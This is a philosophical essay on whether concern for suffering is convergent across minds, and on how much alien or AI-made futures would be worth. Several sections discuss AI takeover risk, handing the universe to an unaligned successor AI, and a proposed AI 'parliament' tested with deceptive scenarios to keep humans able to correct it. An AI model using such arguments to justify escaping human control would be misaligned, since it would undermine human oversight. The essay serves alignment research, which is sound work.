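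Nearly everyone now agrees that slavery is wrong, but societies may not have reached that conclusion independently. Brown argues that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. If so, the agreement is like songbirds' ability to taste sweetness, which evolved once and is now shared by thousands of species. But his claim is too strong. Enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue did not need Britain to show them that slavery was wrong. They rose up in 1791, won their freedom, and founded Haiti in 1804.

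Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* criticizes MacAskill for neglecting revolts like this one, along with war and government payments to slaveowners. People can fight their own enslavement without caring about strangers, and owners can free their slaves for money without caring about them. The end of slavery is therefore weaker evidence about kindness the more it depended on force and payment.

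Some people have acted kindly when they had nothing to gain, such as the British families who stopped buying sugar grown by slaves. They show that humans can come to care about people they will never meet, but they were already disposed to feel distress at another's pain. An intelligent species without that disposition might need much more luck to develop such concern, or might never develop it.

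Yudkowsky and Soares say that they would be sad but not shocked if only 1 per cent of the aliens we met cared about anyone unlike themselves. They think an AI trained to solve problems and predict text would be much less likely to care, though that depends more on training than on evolution. They didn't calculate the 1 per cent, and there are no observations of aliens to base it on. If intelligent life is common, even 1 per cent would mean that this kind of kindness had arisen independently on many worlds. Kindness would then be convergent to a small degree, but still far too rare for humans to rely on.

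## Whether every sentient being cares about pleasure and pain

An intelligent species might manage without kindness to strangers, but it is harder to picture one whose members don't mind being in pain. Nobody has to learn from a tribe or a religion that a burn is unpleasant. Philosophers call the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience its *valence*, and a *sentient being* is a being that has experiences. If every sentient being cares about valence, clear thinking might lead all of them from there to a concern about suffering in general, whatever their history. The argument has four steps:

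1. Some experiences feel bad to the being that has them.
2. A being that has such an experience wants it to stop.
3. The experience is bad because of how it feels, and it doesn't matter whose it is.
4. So every sentient being that thinks clearly has reason to oppose suffering anywhere.

Even an alien that had never met another creature could begin this argument, because it starts from the alien's own experience. The main difficulty is getting from one's own pain to everyone's, but the claim that a being in pain wants it to stop is also less simple than it looks.

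### Pain that no longer bothers the patient

After certain drugs or operations, some patients who were in terrible pain report that they still feel the same sensation but no longer mind it. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) considers a definition of pain that fits these cases, on which a sensation is pain only if the creature feeling it takes it, without reflection, as something to avoid or stop. A grizzly bear can do this without language. On this definition, the patients' sensation stopped being pain once they no longer minded it.

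We call a state pain only if the being in it wants it to stop, so by definition every possible mind in pain wants the pain to stop. This definition leaves open what causes pain in a particular mind. A Pebblesorter might feel pain when it sees a heap of eight pebbles and feel nothing when it breaks an arm.

If pain is instead whatever sensation cuts, burns and broken bones normally produce, then the animals we know dislike it, but some other mind might enjoy it as people enjoy a massage. Street imagines a patient with a broken leg who takes a miracle drug and comes to like the sensation. The patient still has good reason to let the leg heal, because he needs to walk, but Street finds it implausible that the sensation itself gives him a reason to end it.

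The argument from suffering is therefore stronger if it is about unpleasant experiences rather than the sensations of injury. It then applies to any being that has unpleasant experiences, whatever causes them. Such a being can still want other things more than it wants those experiences to end. For example, a marathon runner may want her legs to stop hurting but keep running because she wants even more to finish the race.

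### Two people and one painkiller

Ana has a pain of strength 3 and Ben has one of strength 5. There is only one dose of painkiller, which will stop all the pain of whoever takes it. Suppose each cares only about their own pain, so each one's utility is minus the pain they are left with.

| Who takes the dose | Ana's U | Ben's U | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | 0 | −5 | −5 |
| Ben | −3 | 0 | −3 |

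Ana and Ben each want to take the dose. An impartial observer who added up the pain would give the dose to Ben. Ana can agree that Ben's pain feels bad to him in the same way hers does to her, and that his is stronger, without wanting him to have the dose. Kant mocked this kind of agreement with a remark attributed to King Francis I of France, that he and the emperor Charles V wanted the same thing, namely Milan.

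"Every sentient being cares about pain" can mean that each cares about its own pain or that each cares about everyone's. Experience makes the first claim plausible, but that claim alone does not show that everyone has reason to oppose suffering anywhere.

Henry Sidgwick doubted Darwin's claim that people raised like hive bees would think it a duty to kill their brothers. He thought reason could lead a being to care about the good of others, because he found it self-evident that one individual's good is no more important than another's from the point of view of the universe. But he found it just as credible that a person should pursue his own good. He called this conflict the *dualism of practical reason* and did not resolve it in decades of thought. A clear-thinking alien might also remain undecided between its own good and everyone's.

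Crisp (2025), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, leans towards the impartial side, though he used to defend something like Sidgwick's dualism. He imagines visiting two planets. On one, rational beings throw away something valuable for no reason. On the other, rational beings give up their own good for the sake of others and attach no importance to whose good it is. Crisp finds the first group's rationality more doubtful than the second's. This seems right, but it shows only that unselfishness is not irrational. To test whether selfishness is irrational, he would have to imagine a third planet, where everyone carefully looks after their own interests, as Ana does. Unlike the beings on the first planet, Ana isn't throwing anything away for no reason.

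Crisp also draws on doubts about the self. Derek Parfit came to think that no deep further fact, such as having a soul, makes a person the same over time. If no such fact makes tomorrow's headache Ana's, it is less clear why she should care about it so much more than about Ben's. Crisp points out that an egoist can reply that Ana's experiences still form a connected series, and that she can aim to make that series go as well as possible.

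On a more radical view, which Crisp associates with Buddhism, there is no lasting self, only moments of consciousness. Egoism is then hard to state. But Crisp says we would probably have to give up talk of actions and reasons too, leaving only events that are better or worse. A world with less suffering might still be better, but nobody would have a reason to bring it about.

### Seven emotions and one ancestor

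The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp spent much of his career looking for the brain circuits behind animal emotions. He and Lucy Biven sorted them into seven systems that all mammals share, which he named seeking, rage, fear, lust, care, panic/grief and play. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, summarise what each one does and where it is. The fear system, for example, runs through parts of the amygdala, the hypothalamus and a midbrain region called the periaqueductal gray. It puts an animal in a state it would rather not be in. The panic/grief system becomes active when a young animal loses contact with its carer. Researchers have had more trouble locating the play system.

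Most of this machinery lies beneath the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, which is especially large in humans. Panksepp thought that mammals differ much more in the neocortex than in the older regions below it. Sarma and Hay therefore suggest that human values consist of mammalian values, human thinking and several thousand years of culture. They suspect that many conflicts over values are shallower than they look. If one friend wants Indian food because she likes it spicy and the other wants Italian because he likes noodles, Thai food can satisfy both. This kind of compromise would not have helped with Milan.

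Sarma and Hay rely on Panksepp's account without testing it, and a shared circuit for fearful behaviour doesn't prove a shared feeling of fear. It is still reasonable evidence that other mammals have pleasant and unpleasant experiences.

The pleasure and pain systems that mammals share are poor evidence about minds in general. Mammals inherited these systems from common ancestors, so, like the whales with their broken taste genes, they may count as little more than one case. An alien or a machine would not have inherited them. The octopus would be a better test, because its ancestors separated from ours more than 500 million years ago, before either line had much of a brain. If octopuses feel pain and mind it, unpleasant experience has probably evolved at least twice. Even then, octopuses and mammals both have bodies that can be injured, and a machine might have nothing that works like an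 injury.

The seven systems are also not evidence that a being that cares about its own pain will care about everyone's. The care system is directed mainly at an animal's young and others close to it, and a cat, which has all seven systems, still torments mice.

Sarma and Hay call it *anthropomorphic bias* to assume that any intelligent machine would feel as mammals do. They distinguish this from *anthropomorphic design*, which means deliberately building a machine that resembles the human mind in important ways. They propose giving an AI a rough version of mammalian values as its first guess about what people want, which it would then improve by watching how people behave. An AI wouldn't need to be given these values if every intelligent machine already had them.

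### Does evolution discredit the badness of pain?

*Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad, 2024) adapts a thought experiment from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief could still be true (one species of baobab is native to Australia), but you no longer have a good reason to hold it, because the pill would have given you the belief either way. An *evolutionary debunking argument* treats natural selection like the pill, and aims to show that a moral belief is unjustified, not that it is false.

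Street applies this reasoning to all our values. Nearly everyone thinks they should stay alive, return favours and do more for their own children than for strangers, and natural selection would favour creatures that thought so. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might often feel they should kill other men's children, and the mothers might not hold it against them.

Natural selection's influence on our values is a problem for moral realists. If natural selection has nothing to do with moral truth, Street says, trusting our values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine your course. A realist may answer that people can correct their values by reflecting on them. Street replies that people can judge some of their values only by relying on others, which natural selection also shaped.

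Street considers the scientific hypothesis that natural selection favoured ancestors who could see the moral truth, and thinks a simpler one is better. Parents who felt that they had to feed their children left more descendants than parents who didn't, whether or not the feeling was correct. Pain has a similar explanation. A creature that enjoyed the feeling of its bones breaking would leave few descendants, so evolved animals would dislike that feeling even if nothing were objectively bad.

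A realist could avoid this by accepting that a sensation isn't pain unless the creature minds it. Street replies that the badness of pain would then depend on the creature's attitude, which realists are supposed to deny. But many realists only mean that pain's badness doesn't depend on anyone's *opinion* of it, and they can admit that it depends on how the creature reacts to the sensation. This answer seems enough to defend the claim that Ana's pain is bad for Ana, which Street chose because it was the hardest for her to attack. She thinks that if this claim fails, so does the claim that Ana's pain gives other people a reason to act.

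Street's explanation of why animals dislike pain counts against moral realism, but it is a fairly good reason to expect aliens to dislike pain too. It predicts that animals that evolved and can feel will usually mind being hurt, even if they never discover any moral truth. There could be exceptions. Street suggests that creatures that had evolved like the social insects might value their own survival only as far as it was useful to the community. The explanation also gives no reason to expect a creature to mind the pain of strangers.

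### Impartial, but about what?

de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, reply that Sidgwick's impartial principle escapes the debunking. Natural selection favours creatures that put themselves and their relatives first, so it can't explain why anybody believes that a stranger's good matters as much as their own. They think people reach this belief by reason. The ability to reason helps creatures survive, and creatures that have it can use it to find truths that don't help them survive, as mathematicians do. Rational aliens might then discover impartial benevolence as they would discover that 2 and 3 make 5. This would also settle Sidgwick's dualism, since natural selection does seem to explain why people favour themselves.

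If they are right, reason can lead a mind that cares about its own pain to care about everyone's. But Hauskeller (2015), in *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*, objects that a belief isn't reliable just because evolution doesn't explain it. Evolution doesn't explain the belief that Elvis Presley is still alive, for example. Andes (2019), in *Sidgwick's Dualism of Practical Reason, Evolutionary Debunking, and Moral Psychology*, argues that rational benevolence is open to evolutionary debunking too. Crisp thinks strict egoism escapes it at least as well as benevolence does. Natural selection favours creatures that care about their relatives as well as themselves, so it doesn't explain the belief that we should care *only* about ourselves.

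De Lazari-Radek and Singer also point to thinkers in the Jewish, Christian, Confucian, Buddhist and Hindu traditions who recommended something like universal benevolence. Crisp replies that these traditions mostly base a person's duties on roles or reciprocity, which is very different from counting everyone equally. All these thinkers were also human, so their agreement is weak evidence of what an alien would conclude.

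Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, makes a more damaging objection, which applies even if de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right about everything so far. Their principle is that people should weigh everyone's good equally, but it doesn't specify what is good for anyone. To conclude that we should oppose suffering, they have to add that suffering is bad, and hardly any belief is easier to explain by natural selection. If an evolutionary origin discredits the belief that we should favour our own children, it also discredits the belief that pain is bad. They would then have a duty to be impartial but no account of what is good for anyone.

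Kahane mentions two views about the good life that might survive: ascetic contemplation of deep truths, and a kind of devotion to beauty that might even revel in pain. He doubts that de Lazari-Radek and Singer would want to replace the relief of suffering with either. They could insist that pain is obviously bad on reflection, wherever that belief came from, but parents can say the same about putting their own children first.

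The argument from suffering is especially vulnerable to this objection because it requires both that pain is bad and that everybody's pain counts. The best defence is that people feel the badness of pain directly rather than merely believing in it, so it doesn't matter what evolution would have led them to believe. Kahane answers that a person can know directly what pain is like without knowing directly that it is objectively bad. This distinction is fair, though it may not convince someone in pain. Even if people do know directly that their own pain is bad, that knowledge doesn't extend to anyone else's pain.

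### Which values to give an AI

Dale and Saad ask what debunking arguments mean for people who have to choose an AI's values. The options include whatever humans prefer, whatever a fair vote would select, whatever benefits all sentient beings, and whatever the true moral theory recommends. Dale and Saad don't pick one, but they are wary of human preferences, partly because some humans are sadists. Choosing to aim the AI at the true moral theory is itself a value judgement, so a sweeping enough debunking argument would apply to that choice too.

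Dale and Saad conclude that designers must take debunking arguments into account whichever values they choose. Even an unsound argument could cause trouble if it persuaded an AI. For example, a machine built to oppose suffering on the grounds that every clear thinker sees that suffering is bad might read Street and Kahane and lose confidence in its purpose. Dale and Saad doubt that designers could hide the arguments from a very capable AI for long. Training it to respond to good debunking arguments is also risky, because an AI that learned to give up values that grew out of tribal bias might go on to give up the special importance of friends and family.

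They advise building AIs that change their values too little in response to these arguments rather than too much. A safe AI could become dangerous by responding wrongly, and even a correct response won't fix an AI that is already dangerous. They also want humans to be able to correct an AI's mistakes, and suggest giving power to a parliament of different AIs that can act only when most or all of them agree.

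For example, they describe a parliament of three copies of the language model GPT-4, trained to argue as a utilitarian, a believer in moral duties and a defender of common sense. Researchers would show them made-up evidence that evolution alone explains why people think early death is bad. The three would then vote on whether to kill a person in return for a slightly bigger budget. The person is imaginary, but the AIs don't know that. If even one votes against, the parliament does nothing.

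Dale and Saad report no results, so this is only a proposal. It depends on the members having different weaknesses, but three copies of one model may well have the same weaknesses, for much the same reason that mammals have the same emotions. Doing nothing also isn't always safe, and they admit that the plan would work badly for a self-driving car on a motorway.

### A Vulcan and a machine that feels nothing

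The Vulcans in *Star Trek* suppress their emotions. In his book *Reality+* (2022), the philosopher David Chalmers imagines more extreme Vulcans who have no emotions at all. They see, hear and think consciously, but none of their experiences feels good or bad. They can still have goals, such as learning about the universe. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill one of them to save an hour on the way to work, and he concludes that a being can matter morally even if it can't suffer.

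Chalmers's Vulcans are sentient because they have experiences, but they feel no pleasure or pain. If such beings are possible, not every sentient being cares about its own pleasure and pain. Street's patients make this a little easier to accept, since they still felt a sensation but no longer found it unpleasant. But this happened with only one kind of sensation, and a Vulcan would have to lack valence altogether. A chess program chooses between moves without, as far as anyone knows, feeling anything, so choosing doesn't seem to require valence. Some people may still doubt that a conscious being could want anything if nothing ever felt better or worse to it.

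A Vulcan could not start the argument from suffering with its own pain, so it would have to trust other people when they said that some experiences feel bad. If the badness doesn't depend on whose experience it is, the Vulcan would have as much reason as anyone to oppose it. It might even be fairer than Ana, because it would have no pain of its own to put first.

A machine might have no experiences at all and still detect damage with sensors, avoid damage because a broken machine can't finish its work, and predict precisely what would make a person scream. According to Oxford University Press's essay on superintelligent values, a machine could be superintelligent in practice, meaning extremely good at getting what it aims for, without conscious goals or values. The argument from suffering is about sentient beings, so even if it is sound, it doesn't apply to a machine without experiences.

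A superintelligence that had pleasant and unpleasant experiences might not have them about the same things as people. Suppose the Baker feels dreadful whenever a cheesecake collapses. It can stop that feeling by baking better cheesecakes or, if it can rewrite itself, by removing the feeling. Neither requires it to care about anyone else's suffering. For that, the Baker would need to accept that everyone's pain counts and then to care, which doesn't automatically follow from knowing a moral truth.

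Oxford University Press's essay argues that superintelligences could reliably benefit people only if they knew firsthand what pleasant or distressing experiences are like. That may be a reason to want a superintelligence that can feel, but the ability to feel would not be enough to make it kind, because people who torture others also know firsthand what pain is like.

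## Whether a world full of alien goods would be worth anything

A superintelligence that felt pleasure might not care about people at all, but its pleasure could still be worth something. Suppose a machine like the Baker takes control of every galaxy within reach and fills them with cheesecake. Whether this would be a loss depends on what else those galaxies contain and whose standard we use to judge them.

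### Four cheesecake worlds

In the *Silent Bakery*, a machine without experiences turns everything into cheesecake, and nobody tastes or sees the result. The *Happy Baker* makes the same cheesecakes but is conscious, and feels delight each time one comes out of the oven. In the *Bakers' Republic*, trillions of conscious makers live among the cheesecakes. They fall in love, argue about crusts, start rival schools and mourn their dead, though their lives revolve around something humans find ridiculous. The *Good Neighbours* live like the citizens of the Republic but leave some galaxies to humans and anyone else who wants to live differently.

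In every world except the Good Neighbours' world, we assume that the last humans died of something unrelated before the baking began. Otherwise it would be hard to tell whether we objected to the cheesecake itself or to the killing of the humans.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a world go well. Some count only pleasure minus suffering. Others count how much beings get what they want. Others list things, such as friendship, knowledge, achievement and beauty, that they think are good whether or not anyone wants them. We can also ask what humans would approve of if they knew the relevant facts and thought about them for a long time. The verdicts in the table are rough, and those in the last column are guesses.

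| World | Pleasure | Satisfied preferences | Objective goods | Human approval on reflection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silent Bakery | None | None, or complete if unfelt wants count | Almost none | Very unlikely |
| Happy Baker | Possibly the most | Complete | Few, and no friendship | Unlikely, though some people would approve |
| Bakers' Republic | High | High | Many | Quite possible |
| Good Neighbours | High | High, for more kinds of being | The most | Likeliest of the four |

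The Happy Baker's world could contain the most pleasure, as some invented numbers show. Suppose there are 1,000 galaxies. The Happy Baker gets 12 units of pleasure from each, for a total of 12,000. The Republic, whose citizens also quarrel and grieve, gets 10 from each, for a total of 10,000. If the Good Neighbours also get 10 units per galaxy but give 10 galaxies to humans, who get only 6 from each, their total is 9,900 + 60 = 9,960. So by pleasure alone, making room for humans was a small mistake, and one contented Baker is better than either civilisation. Anyone who finds that absurd probably doesn't believe that only pleasure matters.

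The Silent Bakery is a difficult case for people who measure a world's value by the preferences satisfied in it. Its machine maximizes its utility function but has no experiences. If wanting something doesn't require experience, the machine may have satisfied its preferences better than any other being in history, but if wanting does require experience, the machine had no preferences to satisfy.

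The list of objective goods might also allow the Silent Bakery some value. The philosopher G. E. Moore argued in 1903 that a beautiful world would be better than an ugly one even if nobody could ever see either. A galaxy of cheesecake might be beautiful, but few philosophers have agreed with Moore.

A moral realist can hope that one of these columns is correct for a superintelligence that values cheesecake as well as for humans. Someone who rejects moral realism will say that humans chose the columns, and that a Pebblesorter, which values heaps with a prime number of pebbles, would have added a column for prime numbers.

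### One missing value

In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail, along with the standards people use to revise them.

He would welcome a galactic civilisation of beings whose pleasures he couldn't share and whose life stories he couldn't follow, and he says that this is what the future looks like if things go right. He might therefore be happy with the Bakers' Republic, but he doesn't think it will come about by accident.

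Yudkowsky's argument relies on minds that have nearly all human values but lack one. A mind without boredom may find one excellent experience and replay it forever. A mind that doesn't care whether its feelings are about something real may feel that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either. A mind that doesn't value experience may make real discoveries that nobody is there to enjoy. Yudkowsky admits that he isn't sure this last mind is possible, since consciousness still confuses him.

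Whether these cases support Yudkowsky's conclusion depends on how the parts of value combine. Suppose a good future needs five things, and we score each from 0 to 1. A future that is perfect in four respects and lacks the fifth has an average score of 0.8, but if we multiply the scores, it gets 0. Yudkowsky's conclusion requires something closer to multiplication, at least for some of the parts, though he says that not every single loss would destroy all the value. People who think the Happy Baker's world would be worth quite a lot, despite its monotony, are closer to averaging. Yudkowsky doesn't prove them wrong, but he offers cases that he expects readers to find dismal.

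Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not even share the human sense of boredom. A mind that never tries anything new will miss better options, but he says this gives it reason to explore only while exploring is likely to improve its results. If the Baker knows 1,000 recipes and means to bake a million cheesecakes, it can try each recipe once, which takes 0.1 per cent of the baking, and then make the best one 999,000 times. People still want some novelty after finding their favourite, which he thinks is a quirk of how they evolved.

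The economist Robin Hanson had read all the posts leading up to the essay and still disagreed. He asked whether the universe had been very lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky answered that evolution's path looks lucky only because we judge it by the values it gave us. That explains why the outcome seems lucky, but it also means that a Pebblesorter could use the same argument to conclude that a future without correct heaps would contain almost nothing of value.

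In the discussion that followed, Yudkowsky's guesses were milder than his thesis. He thought that an evolved alien species would very probably have something like pleasure and pain, had a middling chance of getting bored as humans do, and probably wouldn't have a sense of humour. For a machine that maximises paperclips, he gave pleasure and pain a middling chance, and boredom and humour a low one. By those guesses, the Happy Baker isn't far-fetched.

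### How wrong is slightly wrong?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith relays an objection from Katja Grace, who studies AI risk. She points out that Yudkowsky's examples are very specific ways of differing slightly from humans. Although a mind that never gets bored lacks something major, one that gets bored a bit less often than people do might produce a perfectly good future.

The best reply uses a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good guide once people aim at it. Two rankings that agree closely on ordinary options can still disagree on extreme ones. A powerful optimiser searches for extreme options, so it will tend to choose ones on which the rankings disagree.

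Let x be the spoonfuls of sugar in a cheesecake, and suppose that an eater's enjoyment is

V(x) = x − x²/20

The eater's enjoyment, V(x), rises to 5 at ten spoonfuls of sugar, then falls, and is back to 0 at twenty. Suppose a machine's utility is the amount of sugar, U(x) = x. It ranks any two cheesecakes with ten spoonfuls or fewer the same way the eater does. As long as F(c), the set of outcomes within its power, stops at ten, it bakes the cheesecake the eater likes best. When its capability grows and F(c) reaches twenty, it bakes one the eater doesn't enjoy at all, and if F(c) reaches a hundred, it bakes one for which V is −400.

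But suppose the machine mistakenly treats eleven spoonfuls as ideal. The eater's enjoyment is then 4.95, or 99 per cent of the maximum. Making this machine more capable does no further harm, because it can already bake that cheesecake. Both machines were slightly wrong, in that they did well or nearly well in ordinary kitchens, yet one mistake is ruinous at high capability and the other hardly matters. Carlsmith says that the argument from Goodhart's law is not airtight, and that its defenders need to explain much more about when and why the agreement breaks down. Until they do, Yudkowsky's claim is plausible for some errors but unproven for small errors in general.

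### Ice cream and the ant-queen

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, is often told that he is prejudiced in favour of humans. He answers that he would consider it a good outcome if strange artificial or alien minds filled the future and had their own sort of fun. He prefers vanilla ice cream to chocolate and doesn't mind whether an AI agrees, but he wants it to share his broader wish that everybody should have the ice cream they enjoy and that aliens should have what satisfies them too.

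That broader wish is also a human value. We may think fondly of an alien ant-queen and hope that her plans work out, but that doesn't make her care about us. Soares thinks many of his critics assume that an AI would pick up this generosity automatically, because it seems to them much less parochial than a taste for vanilla. Of the cheesecake worlds, they expect the Good Neighbours, while he expects something closer to the Silent Bakery.

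He also denies that open-mindedness means giving equal weight to every possible goal. Suppose the ant-people are about to wipe out a weaker species, which he calls the Fuzzies. A generous person would bargain with the ant-people to save the Fuzzies, and the ant-people's complete indifference to the Fuzzies wouldn't make that person care about them any less. This seems right, because someone who weighed all goals equally would have to be neutral between the Good Neighbours and a machine whose goal was to eliminate them.

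Soares is less insistent than Yudkowsky that a universe needs consciousness to have value. Yudkowsky says that a universe with nobody to witness it might as well not exist. Soares imagines evolved crystal creatures that feel nothing but have a history, a weird culture and interesting conversation. He finds it plausible that people would, on reflection, prefer a universe with these creatures to one where humans never met any aliens. He is more pessimistic about the minds that AI developers are likely to make. He thinks there is about a 90 per cent chance that, if people produced hundreds of unrelated superintelligences, fewer than one in a hundred would be conscious. He calls his numbers rough and unstable, and nobody else can check them because he hasn't set out the ideas about consciousness they rest on.

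Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI safety, accepts that an AI would have to give up some resources to be generous to humans, but suspects that it might not have to give up much. Humans care slightly about what weaker creatures want, even when those creatures can do nothing for them. An AI that cared about people to the same slight degree might leave them a trillionth of the universe's resources. If the reachable universe held a billion galaxies of 100 billion stars each, a trillionth would be 100 million stars, so the Good Neighbours would need to care about people only slightly. Christiano still thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people.

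Soares doubts that slight kindness works so neatly. If he could satisfy all the preferences of fish for five dollars, he might instead spend the money on helping them grow into creatures that understood friendship, and the fish might consider that no better than being killed. Christiano replies that ordinary people who wanted to help some creatures would notice that the creatures hated the plan and try another one. One reader suggests that if an AI can have a trace of kindness, it can also have a trace of other human-like desires, such as enjoying power over others, and then people might prefer that it had ignored them. Christiano grants that an AI might care about humans in ways they would hate, but says this is a different worry from an AI that doesn't care at all.

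### A watch and a paperclip

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and its economic effects, is more sympathetic to the bakers. He doesn't think a person's wish for a luxury watch is, on its own, much worthier than an AI's wish for a paperclip. Fulfilling either wish can do some good if somebody is there to be satisfied. He sees no contradiction in a civilisation of conscious paperclip-makers who enjoy their work, so an arbitrary goal doesn't show that a future is worthless.

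He also thinks such makers would probably be conscious. Consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, and most theories base it on kinds of information processing that a machine could share. And he doubts that an AI trained on human writing would want anything as odd as paperclips.

A *total utilitarian* wants the largest possible sum of well-being, whoever has it. Barnett argues that an AI that faithfully served human preferences might not produce this, because few humans want it. Apart from having children, people mostly create conscious creatures to eat them. They would often rather preserve a wilderness than build a data centre there, even if the data centre could run huge numbers of happy minds. He concludes that a total utilitarian has no clear reason to prefer AIs with human values to AIs without them.

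Barnett's critics can reply that a few dedicated people might matter more than everyone else put together. Suppose that 99 per cent of a human future's resources go on ordinary consumption, and 1 per cent go to people who set out to create good lives and produce 1,000 times as much well-being per unit of resources. These altruists produce 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units of well-being for every 0.99 from the rest, so the watches hardly affect the total. One critic expects most future beings to exist because somebody wanted them to, not as by-products of the economy. Barnett can answer that minds trained on human writing might include such altruists too. But he would need a reason to expect as many of them as among humans, and training on human writing is a weak reason, since he admits that an AI can learn a human concept without adopting the value.

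The cheesecake worlds leave out the killing of everyone alive. Barnett thinks these deaths are the main reason human extinction would be bad, and he counts them as a serious reason to want AIs that share human preferences. He rejects the idea that the human species must continue for its own sake, which he considers a prejudice in favour of one's own kind. Someone can therefore accept all he says about watches and still want very much to prevent a cheesecake world from coming about.

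### Choosing an heir

In 2018 Christiano asked when people should be content to leave the universe to an AI that didn't share their goals. Many people feel they should be glad for their AI descendants, whatever those descendants choose to do. He suspects they are thinking of AIs as children, and says it would be just as accurate to think of them as companies. An automated PepsiCo could spread from star to star, maximising some strange equivalent of profit.

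*Thinking about morally valuable unaligned AI* separates two questions that it describes as subtly related: whether an AI is a *moral patient*, a being whose interests matter for their own sake, and whether it would be a good successor to humanity. Most people think it is wrong to torment a cat, but they wouldn't put a cat in charge of the galaxy. Similarly, the Happy Baker might deserve the same consideration as the cat without deserving control of all the galaxies.

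Christiano explores what a good successor would be like by imagining civilisations that develop inside a computer simulation. One of them might learn about our world and work out how to run it. We could judge that civilisation by asking whether it would have trusted one like ours if our positions were reversed.

The riskier it is to refuse a successor, the less good the successor has to be to justify handing over control. Call the value of a future under human control 1, and let r be the chance that people lose everything while trying to keep that control. Trying to keep control is then worth 1 − r. If r is 10 per cent, handing over is better only if the successor is worth more than 0.9. If r is 30 per cent, the successor has to be worth more than 0.7. The Bakers' Republic might fall between the two, so that handing over to it would be better at the higher risk but not at the lower one.

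One reader objected that the idea is confused, because if we would happily give the universe to some civilisation, we must be hoping that its values are roughly like ours, and in that case it is aligned. The reader is right that nobody can call a successor good without some standard, and that humans have to start from their own. But an AI that tries to do what people want is still different from one whose own projects people would admire. For example, people might admire the citizens of the Bakers' Republic even though they don't work for anybody.

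Christiano still thinks it is better to build an aligned AI. People who have one can hand the future to somebody else later, but they can't count on getting it back once they've handed it over.

### Are other people any safer?

If small differences in values ruin the future, we have reason to fear other humans as well as AIs. Carlsmith asks how far this distrust should go. Some of his friends would be happy with two futures that Yudkowsky finds dismal, one in which a mind repeats a single perfect experience forever and another in which it lives on feelings with nothing real behind them. If they still thought so on reflection, they would be roughly equivalent to a paperclip-maker from Yudkowsky's point of view.

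Carlsmith uses an analogy from the blogger Scott Alexander, in which moral theories are like trains that share a stretch of track before heading to different cities. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who care about rules all agree that you should give to charity and not rob the poor, because they built their theories to fit the same everyday cases. Beyond those cases, even utilitarians disagree with each other. Those who count both happiness and suffering want a universe full of bliss, while some of those who count only suffering would prefer an empty one.

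Followed to its end, this reasoning implies that each person can trust only themselves, and not even themselves for long, since reading a book or falling in love might slightly change their values. Neither Carlsmith nor Yudkowsky accepts this conclusion. Carlsmith offers it as a warning that some of the premises need revising, and he thinks a great many humans would use the universe far better than by filling it with paperclips.

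A natural reply is that people would come to agree if they thought for long enough. A more specific version is that anyone who took charge would end up consulting everybody else, because most people care somewhat about what others want, and their selfish wishes are soon satisfied when whole galaxies are available. Carlsmith calls such hopes convenient and, so far, undefended. He adds that if humans are safe for one another because their selfish wishes are soon satisfied, engineers might try to give AIs wishes of the same kind.

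This point makes the Good Neighbours look better than their place in the pleasure column suggests. People who can't agree on what the universe is for may still agree to divide it, as long as each can be content with a share. The machine that wanted eleven spoonfuls might be content with a share, though the sugar machine never could be.

### Manners for newcomers

In all the positions so far, humans judge alien goods by human standards, even when they try hard to be fair. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that perhaps we should judge human goods by nonhuman standards instead. Humans are probably not the most powerful beings in existence, because the universe may be infinite and contain many advanced civilisations, we may be living in somebody's simulation, or there may be a god. Bostrom calls whatever beings have the most influence at the largest scale the *cosmic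 host*, and thinks they may have norms, as countries and clubs do.

People would have selfish reasons to respect these norms, since the host might treat them better if they did. Bostrom also gives three moral reasons. First, morality might partly consist of such norms. Second, it might tell us to defer to others even when we disagree, as you might leave the window open in a sleeping compartment because everyone else wants it that way, though you are strong enough to shut it. Third, the host might know more about morality than we do. If there are moral truths, it would be odd for one species with a peculiar history to be better at finding them than beings who surpass it at every other kind of thinking.

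Bostrom concludes that people should try to build a superintelligence that is a good cosmic citizen, modest and cooperative, and shouldn't insist that human norms prevail no matter what. He thinks it matters whether the superintelligence can be content with limited resources. Humans would much rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 per cent chance of a hundred. A Baker who wants as many cheesecakes as possible would be indifferent, because the expected number is the same. It would take the gamble for 101 galaxies, so the host might find it a difficult neighbour.

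But nobody knows what the host wants, and it might want something dreadful. Bostrom mentions that attempts at alignment might fail in the same direction across many civilisations. If most of the host were machines that had come to love cheesecake in this way, they might prefer that humans fail too and add another Silent Bakery. Their numbers and power wouldn't make that good. Bostrom can reply that he asks for cooperation and humility rather than obedience in matters of taste, and that a superintelligence could find out what the norms are before anyone acted on them. This reply deals better with our ignorance of what the host wants than with the objection that the host has no authority over what is good. Its members may deserve some say in matters that affect them, but it doesn't follow that they know what is valuable.

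A critic who examined the proposal in 2026 found grounds to doubt each of its assumptions. It assumes that advanced civilisations are rational in some shared sense, can coordinate across enormous distances, and care about what happens far away. It also assumes that their preferences give us reasons to act and that a superintelligence could discover those preferences. Messages between stars take years or millennia, so bargaining would be very slow. Some civilisations might hide, sleep until the universe is colder and computing takes less energy, or not care. The critic also calls a rule domination rather than a norm if it holds only because a stronger party can impose it with almost no effort.

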